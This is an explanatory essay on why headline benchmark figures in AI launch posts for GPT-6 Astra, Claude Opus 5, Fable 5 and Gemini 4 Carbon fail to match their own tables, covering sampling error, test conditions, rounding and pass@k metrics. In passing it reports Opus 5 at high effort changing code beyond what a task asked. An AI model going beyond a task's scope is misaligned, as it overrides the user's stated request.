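# Why headline benchmark numbers in AI model launch posts fail to match their own supporting figures

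## Launch posts, coding benchmarks and what a score records

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. Companies that build large language models run many benchmarks on each new model and publish the results in a launch post on release day. The post opens with its headline figures, which are a few scores or a ranking based on them. The supporting figures appear further down in tables, footnotes and appendices, and in a separate technical document. The headline and supporting figures sometimes do not match. The cause may be a typing error, a difference in testing method, or a flattering choice of comparison.

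### The layers of a launch post

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the model of that name in September 2026, follows the usual structure. It opens with several claims, including a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It then covers each field of work in a separate passage, which in most launch posts includes a bar chart. The coding passage begins "GPT-6 Astra is the best model for software engineering to date" and gives no benchmark number in its text.

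The tables near the end give Astra's FrontierMath result as 97.6%, and six rows on coding compare it with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models from Anthropic and one Gemini model from Google. Under the tables, OpenAI says that each score is the highest achieved at any reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much computation a model spends on an answer. It also says that ChatGPT may behave slightly differently from the versions it tested. In one of the seventeen footnotes that follow, OpenAI discloses that it lifted a six-hour time limit for its own two models on a hacking test.

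The post links to a system card, a longer document in which the developer covers the model's tests and risks. The last layer consists of leaderboards that a benchmark's makers or independent evaluators run, outside the company's control. The software developer Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed one such run because the AI companies had not reported the results themselves and every model had received the same system prompt.

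### From one bug report to a percentage

That leaderboard belongs to SWE-bench, for years the most familiar source of coding numbers in launch posts. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects (*SWE-bench*, 2023). They kept those that had resolved a reported issue, had added tests and still ran properly, which left 2,294 tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of these, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

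One of the 500 concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django's two username checks accept a name that ends in a line break. Both checks use a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches at the end of a text but also just before a final line break. Grosse proposed ending the pattern with `\Z` instead, which matches only at the very end.

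A model attempting this task receives the text of the report and a copy of Django's code from before the fix. It is not given the tests or the fix itself. It works through a harness, the software that sets its tools, memory, prompts and limits, and submits a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The Django developers' patch replaces `$` with `\Z` in two places.

The grading program then takes a fresh copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs everything. Some tests failed before the repair and should now pass. Others passed before and must still pass, to show that the patch has broken nothing. A later version of the test file, Debian's *test_validators.py*, lists names that each check must reject, including "trailingnewline" followed by a line break, and names that it must accept, such as "jean-marc". Grosse's pattern also began with a different symbol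 from the one Django kept, but the two behave identically here, so either solution passes. Jimenez and colleagues count a task as resolved only when every test in both groups passes, so a patch that repairs only one of the two checks fails.

The score is the percentage of the 500 tasks that a model passes, so 375 passes give 75.0% and each further pass adds 0.2 points. It doesn't show how close the failed attempts came, and faults in the tests can make it wrong. OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or problem description of 59.4% of them. A model can also pass a task by remembering the solution. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the developers' patch for the Django task when given little more than the task's identifier. OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark for these reasons.

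Four other benchmarks recur in recent coding claims. SWE-bench Pro, introduced with 1,865 problems from 41 repositories (Deng and Da, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025), applies the same kind of hidden test to longer tasks. Terminal-Bench has a model carry out work through a computer's command line, and *Terminal-Bench* (2026) presents a version with 89 tasks. According to the research institute Epoch AI, DeepSWE consists of 113 programming tasks that the company Datacurve wrote from scratch, so that no published solution exists for a model to have learned. FrontierCode, built at the company Cognition by Lu, Pan and colleagues (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026), tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code.

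### What must stay fixed

A benchmark score measures a model's performance under particular conditions, so two scores are comparable only to the extent that those conditions match. Seven conditions matter most.

- The model checkpoint, meaning the exact saved version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refuses some tasks close to biology or computer security, so the evaluator Vals AI, in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), let two other Claude models step in. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 85.02% with their help and 79.03% when Vals AI counted those tasks as failures.
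- The harness. Terminal-Bench lists a model together with its harness, for example GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex, because the pair earns the score.
- The reasoning effort. The DeepSWE leaderboard has a separate entry for each effort level, while Lu and colleagues report only the level at which a model did best.
- The number of attempts. A model that may try a task four times will solve more tasks at least once than a model with a single try.
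- The task set. The name SWE-bench covers several sets, and the SWE-bench guide to them includes the original 2,294 tasks, the 500 of Verified and 300 in nine programming languages.
- The benchmark's version. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Ryan Marten of Terminal-Bench reports, the team removed 8 tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task the same eight-hour limit. Its numbering now signals what a change requires: a new first digit means running the models again, a new second digit means only marking the old answers again, and a new third digit leaves old scores standing.
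- The grader. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* relies on a program that checks what the finished code does, in a clean copy of the environment. FrontierCode combines tests with a weighted list of quality criteria, some of them marked by a language model, and gives zero to any solution that misses an essential one. A FrontierCode score of 53% is therefore an average mark, and the share of tasks solved is a different number.

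A launch post rarely has room for all seven beside each figure. Most of them end up in footnotes or in the system card.

### Sampling error

Suppose all seven stay fixed. The score would still come out a little differently on another 500 bugs of the same kind. If *p* is the model's underlying success rate and *n* the number of tasks, and if the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool, the standard error of the measured rate is

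SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At *p* = 0.75, the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is about 1.9 percentage points for 500 tasks and about 4.1 points for the 113 tasks of DeepSWE. The measured score will lie within two standard errors of the underlying rate about 95% of the time.

| Task set | Tasks | Standard error at 75% (points) | Approximate 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
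| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.9 | ±3.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 4.1 | ±8.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 5.3 | ±10.4 |

These margins are large compared with the gaps that decide a ranking. In the DeepSWE row of the Astra post, the top three models score 74.1%, 73.8% and 73.7%. The gap between first and third is 0.4 percentage points, which is smaller than the almost 0.9 points a single task is worth.

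Repeating the test reduces the error, but by less than the number of attempts suggests. The DeepSWE leaderboard runs every configuration four times, which makes 452 attempts. Putting *n* = 452 into the formula gives 2.0 points, which is too low because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. Four runs reduce the randomness from the model's answers but not from the choice of the 113 tasks, so the true standard error is between 2.0 and 4.1 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives "clustered" formulas for repeated runs like these. They can give standard errors more than three times as large as the simple formula does, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results.

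If two models score near 75% on 500 tasks and the scores are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.7 points. But the models normally face the same tasks, so Miller recommends taking the difference task by task. If the first model solves 30 tasks that the second misses, the second solves 20 that the first misses, and they agree on the other 450, the first leads by 2.0 points. The standard error of that lead is 1.4 points, which is smaller but still too large to make the lead secure. Readers cannot calculate it from the two percentages alone, because it depends on which tasks each model solved.

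Sampling error can make it unclear whether one model is better than another, but it cannot explain why a launch post's chart shows 75.0% and the table below it shows 73.1% for the same run. A run has one result, even if that result is a noisy measure of ability.

### Five kinds of mismatch

The simplest mismatch is a display or copying error, such as a mistyped digit or a bar drawn at the wrong height. Arithmetic can sometimes expose one. In an inconsequential example, the original SWE-bench paper gives the best model, Claude 2, a score of 1.96% in the abstract and 1.97% in a results table. No whole number of solved tasks out of 2,294 gives 1.97%, because 45 tasks make 1.96% and 46 make 2.01%. Dividing 45 by the 2,281 patches that Claude 2 produced does give 1.97%, so the table may use a different denominator for that score. But the neighbouring column fits 2,294, and a copying error seems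 at least as likely.

A launch post can also claim more than its table supports, even when every number is correct. OpenAI's sentence about the best model for software engineering covers a whole field. In the table beneath it, Astra leads on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE but scores 53.3% on the harder FrontierCode set, against 53.5% for Claude Fable 5. That gap is far too small to establish that Fable 5 is the better model, but the result does not support a claim of first place for Astra either.

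Sometimes the score is right but the description of the test is wrong. Willison first described the February leaderboard as a test on 2,294 problems, then added a correction that the team had used the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The percentages stayed the same, but they referred to a smaller set of problems that engineers had screened.

Differences in test conditions between columns of the same table are harder to spot. For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking it to write clean code that follows the project's conventions and to avoid needless test files. OpenAI gives the message in a footnote and says it did not optimise the message for the test. There is a case for including it because it resembles one that Astra receives in ordinary use, but it also asks for much of what FrontierCode rewards. Unequal conditions can also lower the score of a company's own product.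 On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% against Astra's 39.0%, and OpenAI attributes the low figure in the footnote to a limit of 300 turns. With fewer limits, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.5%.

Finally, sources may differ from one another or change over time. Jimenez and colleagues report 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, the smaller set, but the project's online guide lists 534. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to other developers in February 2026, then withdrew the recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither page contains a misprint, but a reader who finds only the February one will get advice that OpenAI no longer gives.

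Ordinary rounding belongs to none of these kinds. A figure of 98% stands for anything from 97.5% up to 98.5%, so the 98% at the top of the Astra post and the 97.6% in its table are the same result at two levels of precision. Two figures match if the more exact one, rounded to the same number of digits as the other, gives the same value. Rounding twice can produce a mismatch. For example, 74.46% becomes 74.5% and then 75%, although the original value rounds to 74%. A one-point discrepancy between whole-number figures may therefore be due only to double rounding.

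When a company's score differs from an outsider's, the two have usually run different tests under the same name, so the gap is not an internal contradiction. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes an evaluation with its own prompt, tools and token limits, no network access, and only the 484 of 500 tasks that run reliably on its machines. Scores improved significantly when Epoch AI overhauled this setup in February 2026. The gap between a company's score and an outsider's can be small, as with Claude Opus 5 on a science version of Terminal-Bench. The software company Vellum notes that Anthropic's launch table gave the model 29.0%, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for the scores in that row, while the public leaderboard gave it 30.0%, using three trials per task and the Claude Code harness. Both figures can be accurate. A large gap would be a reason to compare the two setups,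 but Anthropic's post would contradict itself only if it gave two different figures for the same run.

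## Launch claims compared with the tables beneath them

The easiest way to check a headline figure is to compare it with the tables in the rest of the post. This requires neither access to the model nor knowledge of how the developer ran its tests. The same four steps work for any launch post.

1. Copy the claim word for word, with its qualifiers. "The best model" and "the best model at this price" need different evidence.
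2. Find every row that bears on the claim, under whatever heading. A test of general ability may sit in a table for office work.
3. Note the highest score in each row, the model that earned it and the size of the lead. Match each score to its column heading, because an empty cell makes it easy to credit the wrong model.
4. Read the footnotes and captions. One model may have had extra help, or two numbers in a row may come from different runs.

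A table supports a claim of first place if the model leads in every relevant row. If the model leads in some and trails in others, the table does not support the claim as written but might support a narrower one.

The three posts below come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They suit this comparison because they are prominent and have long tables, but a sample chosen that way cannot show how common mismatches are. Estimating that would require drawing posts at random from a full list of launch posts and checking every claim in each.

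### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's opening text lists software engineering among six fields in which it calls Astra "state-of-the-art", and the coding passage calls Astra the best model for software engineering "to date". Neither sentence limits the claim by price, speed or type of programming, so all six coding rows are relevant. Five are individual tests. The sixth is an index that combines several coding tests into one number, produced by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently of their developers. The scores below are as of September 5, 2026, two days after the launch, with the highest in each row in bold.

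| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | **57.9%** | 55.8% | 44.5% | 52.6% | 37.3% | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | **74.1%** | 67.4% | 69.9% | 73.7% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 63.6% | **64.9%** | 63.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 50.9% | **53.5%** | 53.4% | 47.5% | 43.6% |
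| Internal Database Migration Tasks | **63.9%** | 57.8% | 50.3% | – | 42.7% | – |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | – | 67.2 | **68.1** | 65.1 | 61.2 |

Astra leads three of the six rows, Fable 5 leads both FrontierCode rows, and Opus 5 leads the index. Astra's widest lead, 6.1 points, is on a private test that OpenAI built, and two of the five rival models have no score on it. Its lead on Terminal-Bench is 2.1 points, fewer than two of the 66 tasks, and its lead on DeepSWE is 0.3 points, less than one task. Its deficits in the other three rows are just as small. None of these gaps, on its own, is strong evidence about which model is better, but a set of near-ties, half of which favor other models, is not enough to support a claim to be the best.

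A looser reading of "best" gives OpenAI's claim some support. Astra leads more rows than any other model and has the highest average over the five rows where both it and Opus 5 have scores, 63.4 against 62.3 for Opus 5. But averaging unlike scores is crude, and nearly all of the difference comes from Terminal-Bench. Without that row, both models average 64.7. Astra also beats Claude Fable 5.1, the newest Claude model in the table, in all five rows where both have scores, so "Better than Claude Fable 5.1 on every coding test we can compare" would have matched the table. OpenAI's broader claim also covers two older Claude models, whose scores contradict it.

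OpenAI sent Astra an extra request for clean code, which makes its FrontierCode result a little worse than it looks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar trial. At its higher effort settings, Opus 5 tended to change more code than a task required, and the grader marked it down. A brief instruction to stay within the task's scope recovered the performance on most of those tasks. Anthropic published the scores without the instruction, and OpenAI's table uses those scores. Astra therefore had a helpful message that Opus 5 did not, yet it still finishes 0.1 points behind on the Main set. OpenAI gives no score for Astra without the message, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it helped.

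OpenAI's table is generous to Opus 5 on DeepSWE, crediting it with 73.7% when Anthropic's own card reports 68.8%. OpenAI could have shown a larger lead by citing Anthropic's figure. Zeeb (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, a launch-day article for Vellum, notes that the public DeepSWE leaderboard already had Opus 5 at around 74%, which is probably where OpenAI got its number. Zeeb also notes that the table omits Muse Spark 1.3, for which Meta had reported 75.4% earlier that week. Including that model would have moved Astra out of first place in the row.

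Zeeb reached a similar conclusion about the coding claim, calling the table "more contested than that sentence". The article's Terminal-Bench row has slightly lower scores for three models, including Astra, because OpenAI edited the post after launch, but the same model leads in both versions. In the index row, the article lists 68.1 for Fable 5 and 67.2 for Fable 5.1, but OpenAI's table lists those scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5, respectively. The error probably came from the empty cell under Fable 5.1, which makes it easy to read every later score one column too far to the left.

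The mismatch is larger for OpenAI's opening line, which calls Astra the "world's most intelligent" model. The closest thing to a measure of general ability in the post is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores for agentic work, coding and reasoning. OpenAI lists it last in the table for professional work. Astra scores 61.2, fourth of six models, behind Fable 5.1 (65.7), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5 (62.1), and only 0.3 points above OpenAI's own earlier model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects, Astra scores 57.2% with tools, the lowest of the four published scores. The Claude models score between 63.6% and 65.0%.

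In other rows, Astra leads the next model by almost ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4 and by 2.5 points on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles. These results could support OpenAI's sentence if intelligence means skill at hard mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles, but defining it as breadth would favor Fable 5.1. OpenAI never says which definition it is using. The text of its post discusses several of the tests that Astra wins but omits the Intelligence Index and Humanity's Last Exam.

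The post's superlatives are the problem, but the numbers in its text agree with the supporting figures. The 98% on FrontierMath is the table's 97.6%, rounded. OpenAI says that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer, Astra took about 47% less time per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, which matches the stated times of roughly 40 and 75 minutes. The quoted OSWorld scores, 72.6% and 65.7%, match the table exactly, as do the quoted scores on the hacking tests.

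OpenAI's claim also holds for most of the other fields on its list. Astra leads every row for computer use and cybersecurity, and it has the top score on the one browsing test. It also leads all four rows in the table for science and health, but in three of them the only other model with a score is GPT-5.6 Sol. Those three rows show that OpenAI has improved on its own last model, but they can't show that Astra leads the field. According to a footnote, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 refuse most of the questions in those three tests, but the footnote gives no reason for the empty cells under Opus 5 and Gemini. Terminal-Bench Science, in the table for academic tests, is better evidence for the science claim, because Astra scores 64.6% there and Fable 5.1 scores 52.6%.

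### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026, as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* calls the model "the new state-of-the-art" on "coding and knowledge work evaluations like Frontier-Bench and GDPval-AA". Frontier-Bench, from the team behind Terminal-Bench, consists of 74 hard command-line tasks and is unrelated to FrontierCode. The model's system card has six rows of coding results, with the highest score in each in bold.

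| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 79.2% | 64.6% | **80%** | 69.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | **89.5%** | – | 86.6% | 84.4% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | **59.4%** | – | 54.1% | 38.4% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 68.8% | **72.7%** | 69.7% | 59.0% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.4% | 47.5% | **53.5%** | 46.5% |
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | **43.3%** | 34.4% | 33.8% | 21.1% |

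Opus 5 leads three of the six rows, as many as Astra does, and in two of those three it is compared only with other Claude models. If Anthropic had called Opus 5 the best model for software engineering, its table would have supported the claim no better than OpenAI's does. But Anthropic named a particular benchmark, and Opus 5 does come first on it. The post also concedes at the start that Opus 5 "comes close to" Fable 5. The word "like" is the weak point, because a reader could take it to mean that Opus 5 leads on coding tests in general, which the table doesn't support.

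The more detailed claim about Frontier-Bench is that Opus 5 beats all other models and more than doubles the score of Opus 4.8. Opus 5 scored 43.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 21.1%, a ratio of 2.05, so the doubling claim narrowly holds. The footnotes matter here because Anthropic published results from two separate sets of runs. Harbor, which maintains the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, produced the figures in the system card's summary table. Anthropic ran the test again on its own machines to see how the score varies with the effort setting and charted those results in the launch post.

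| Model | Harbor's run | Anthropic's own run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 43.3% | 44.4% at extra-high effort, 43% at maximum |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 37.5% at maximum effort |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 33.7% at maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 18.7% |

Opus 5's scores of 43.3% and 44.4% come from separate runs, the first Harbor's and the second Anthropic's. The summary table uses Harbor's run, and Anthropic discloses its own in a footnote to the post and in the card. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.9 points in Harbor's run and by 6.9 in Anthropic's, so the summary table shows the result more favorable to Opus 5. In Harbor's run, Sol used Codex, OpenAI's own harness. In Anthropic's, both models used the same neutral harness, and Sol scored about three points higher than in Harbor's.

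With only 74 tasks, neither margin is reliable. If the two scores were independent, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 8 points. The actual error is smaller because the scores share tasks and each task was attempted five times, but the published percentages aren't enough to calculate how much smaller. Opus 5 did come first in both sets of runs, which is what Anthropic claimed.

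The effort settings cause a different confusion. In Anthropic's run, Opus 5 scored 25% on Frontier-Bench at low effort, 39% at high, 44.4% at extra-high and 43% at maximum. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reported the drop at maximum effort and added an explanation from Cheng-Yuan Lee, a developer of FrontierCode, who said that at higher effort Opus 5 rewrites code nobody asked it to touch and loses marks for it. That explanation fits FrontierCode and agrees with Anthropic's account of the model's behaviour on that benchmark. Anthropic attributes the 1.4-point drop on Frontier-Bench to noise, which is plausible for a test of this size.

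According to the caption of the summary table in Anthropic's card, Opus 5 ran at maximum effort "unless otherwise noted". The 53.4% on FrontierCode came from medium effort, where the model did best, and Anthropic notes this three pages later, under a chart. The score is correct, but anyone who copies the row and the caption together will attach the wrong effort setting to it.

Anthropic also says in the post that Opus 5 comes within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a coding test from the software company Cursor, at half the cost per task. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Opus 5 at 70% and $8.23 per task, and Fable 5 at 70.5% and $17.32. These figures support the cost claim. The score gap is 0.5 percentage points, or 0.7% in relative terms, so the post's "0.5%" is a minor wording error.

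On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns the rules of unfamiliar games, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 scored three times as high as the next-best model. The card's figures are 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a ratio of 3.9, so Anthropic understated its own result. One such case doesn't prove much, but it illustrates that loose wording can understate a result as well as overstate it, and that a mismatch alone is poor evidence of an intent to mislead.

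### Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro

The Opus 5 card lists Claude Fable 5 at 80% on SWE-bench Pro, which looks like a quiet downward revision. The Decoder reported a score of 80.3% when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a little over six weeks before Anthropic published the card. Rounding is an unlikely explanation because the table gives the other scores in the row to one decimal place.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June launch covers two products with the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, open only to selected partners, scored 80.3%, and Claude Fable 5, the public version, scored 80%. When Fable 5's safety filters flag a request, it goes to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says this is why Fable 5 scores slightly lower on some tests. Fable 5's score was therefore 80% from the start, and the press report had given it Mythos 5's score. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench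 Pro, the difference would be about two tasks.

The same double identity complicates the main claim of the June post, in which Anthropic called Fable 5 state-of-the-art on "nearly all tested benchmarks". The card's summary table has 26 rows, and Fable 5 has a score in 11 of them. It beats every model in those rows except Anthropic's two restricted Mythos models, so the claim holds there among generally available models. The other 15 rows give a score for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. The Mythos 5 score is a fair stand-in for most subjects but a poor one for the two biology rows, because at launch Opus 4.8, an older model, answered most biology questions sent to Fable 5.

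### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google DeepMind puts the announcement, results table and customer quotes for its Gemini 4 models on one product page. The claim above the table is "Frontier performance in complex workflows". The table has three rows for coding.

| Test | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-sweep | **9.6%** | 9.5% | 2.9% | 3.6% | – |
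| FrontierSWE 2 | 61.2% | **65.5%** | 56.3% | 62.3% | 55.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | **65.2%** | 59.1% | 52.0% | 59.6% | 57.1% |

Carbon leads Terminal-Bench by 5.6 points and SWE-sweep by a negligible 0.1, and it comes third on FrontierSWE 2. Overall, it has the highest score in 14 of the table's 17 rows. The other two exceptions are computer use, where it trails Opus 5.5 by 5.7 points, and research mathematics, where it trails its sibling Argon by 4 points. If "frontier" means at or near the best available, the table supports the claim.

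The claim matches the table partly because it is vague. "Frontier" has no fixed threshold, and a model that came second in every row would probably still qualify. Google could have made a stronger claim, for instance that Carbon leads most of the tests listed, and the table would have supported it. Claims this vague seldom contradict a company's own figures, but readers also learn less from them.

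Google also printed the rows it lost, as it had done before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August for a cheaper model, lists 65.3% for that model on DeepSWE and 69.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The same table lists 43.6% for the Google model on the Main set of FrontierCode. A few weeks later, OpenAI's Astra table listed the same score for that model's successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two versions may have scored the same to a tenth of a point, or the older model's score may have ended up in the newer model's column. Such an error wouldn't change the ranking, because Gemini is far behind in that row.

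Companies copy scores for rival models from one another's tables. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, a methods note for an earlier model, says that figures for other companies' models come from those companies' own reports unless it states otherwise. The Gemini 4 table reproduces OpenAI's scores accurately where the two tables overlap. Both list Astra at 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a hacking test.

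Tables sometimes repeat a score without its test conditions. OpenAI lifted the six-hour limit on ExploitGym for its own models. Google's table repeats the 42.4% beside Carbon's 54.8% but leaves the notes column blank. OpenAI says the limit makes little difference because its models work quickly, so the omission is probably harmless here, but a reader can't tell from Google's table that the limit was lifted.

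### Evidence outside the tables

OpenAI could reasonably reply that a claim about the best model for software engineering need not summarise one table. The company can also draw on its own daily use of the model and on customers' private tests, which may resemble real work more closely than a public benchmark on which the top models differ by 0.2 points. The table would then be only part of the evidence, and we wouldn't expect every row to agree with the overall judgement.

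The post does contain some evidence of this kind. John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street reports that Astra delivers "state-of-the-art performance on our internal coding benchmarks" and that its code needs less reworking. Silas Alberti of Cognition praises it on an "internal testing benchmark". Both are informed users, and Jane Street's statement bears directly on the claim. But neither gives a score, the only model either compares with Astra is OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI chose which customers to quote. Alberti's praise also covers only Astra's skill at checking software and reporting what it found. Cognition publishes scores for writing code on its public benchmark, FrontierCode, where Astra comes in just behind Fable 5.

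Testimonials are also weak evidence because every company has them. The Opus 5 post quotes more than twenty early customers. One calls the model "a clear step up" on financial modelling, and another says it beat every other Claude model on the customer's internal tests, with a 22% gain over Opus 4.7 on the hardest coding tasks. Google's page has a dozen similar quotes. Private tests like these may well be sound, but if they support OpenAI's claim, they support its rivals' claims too, so an outsider can't use them to choose between the claims.

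Independent results are a better test of the defence. If OpenAI knew something that its table failed to capture, outside tests soon after the launch should have picked it up, and to some extent they did. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that on launch day Artificial Analysis rated Astra level with Fable 5 on its Coding Agent Index, at a lower cost. Six days later the firm published results on a new scale that put Astra level with Fable 5.1 at 62 points, two ahead of Opus 5, which leads the same index in OpenAI's table. On the Intelligence Index, also on a new scale, Astra rose from fourth place to a tie for first with Fable 5.1 at 53 points.

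OpenAI's judgement was closer to these later results than its own table was, though Astra only shared first place. Astra cost about 60% as much per coding task as Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis did not reproduce one of the three coding leads in OpenAI's table. When it ran DeepSWE, Astra scored 68% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72%, whereas OpenAI's table had put Astra ahead.

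## Metric labels, omitted problems and benchmark versions

Comparing a headline number with a table only works if the numbers in each row measure the same thing. A developer can calculate a score correctly and still give it a misleading label. Usually the label omits how many attempts the model had, which problems counted, or which version of the benchmark was used. Readers can often use the published figures to work out what is missing.

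### Counting attempts

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose a model attempts four tasks four times each.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | solved | solved | solved | solved |
| B | solved | failed | solved | solved |
| C | failed | failed | solved | failed |
| D | failed | failed | failed | failed |
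| Score for the run | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |

These sixteen results can produce several different scores.

- Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in a single attempt. A developer who made only one run would report 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on luck.
- Avg@4 is the average of the four runs, 50%. It estimates the same quantity as pass@1 with less noise, and many developers simply call it pass@1.
- Pass@4 is the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts. Only task D never succeeds, so it is 75%.
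- Pass^4, written with a caret, is the share solved in all four attempts. Only task A qualifies, so it is 25%.
- A best-of-4 score depends on a selector, a program that picks one of the four answers to each task without seeing the hidden tests. Only the chosen answer counts. The result here could be anything from 25% to 75%, because no selector can rescue task D or spoil task A.

Snorkel AI (2026) avoids the confusion by publishing pass^3, pass@1 and pass@3 separately on the leaderboard for its coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. It explains each in a few words, such as "solved on all three trials".

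If a model has probability *p* of solving one particular task and its attempts are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Therefore

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At *p* = 0.5, four attempts give 93.75%. A model can therefore gain more than 40 points from a change of metric alone.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, and using the observed success rate in the formula underestimates pass@*k* on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) instead estimates pass@*k* as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where *c* is the number of successes in *n* attempts and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, pass@4 is 1 − 35/210, or 83.3%, compared with 76.0% from the simple formula.

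*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes how the pass@k label becomes meaningless when evaluators mistakenly count the test cases for one answer as separate attempts. If an answer passes nine of its ten tests, they would report a "pass@1" of 90% and a "pass@2" of 100%, even though the model tried once and failed the task.

### Why four attempts helped so little on SRE-Bench

In the Astra post, OpenAI gives both kinds of score for SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved 1 − 0.441⁴, or 96.2%, within four attempts.

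The shortfall arises because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The formula holds for a single task, but a benchmark's pass@*k* is the average over all its tasks. A model with an even chance on every task has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@4 of about 94%. Sol is much closer to a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, which would score 50% on both.

Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* and gave Sol four attempts at each of 262 binaries (compiled programs). Its score of 68.7% means that it solved 180 binaries at least once and failed all four attempts at the other 82. If its attempts had been equally likely to succeed on every binary, it would have failed all four at only about 10. About 81% of its attempts on the 180 solved binaries succeeded, so it had little to gain from retrying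 those.

The leaderboard in Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) breaks down results by program type. In a separate test, Sol fully solved 66% of the network-protocol binaries, 44% of the file-compression binaries and none of the games.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* shows the same pattern on a much smaller scale, in two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six problems (13%) and together they solved eight (17%), so both runs solved four of the same problems. If all 48 had been equally hard for the model, the expected overlap would have been less than one problem. Epoch AI calls the 17% a pass@2, although one run used the ChatGPT web app and the other Epoch AI's own harness.

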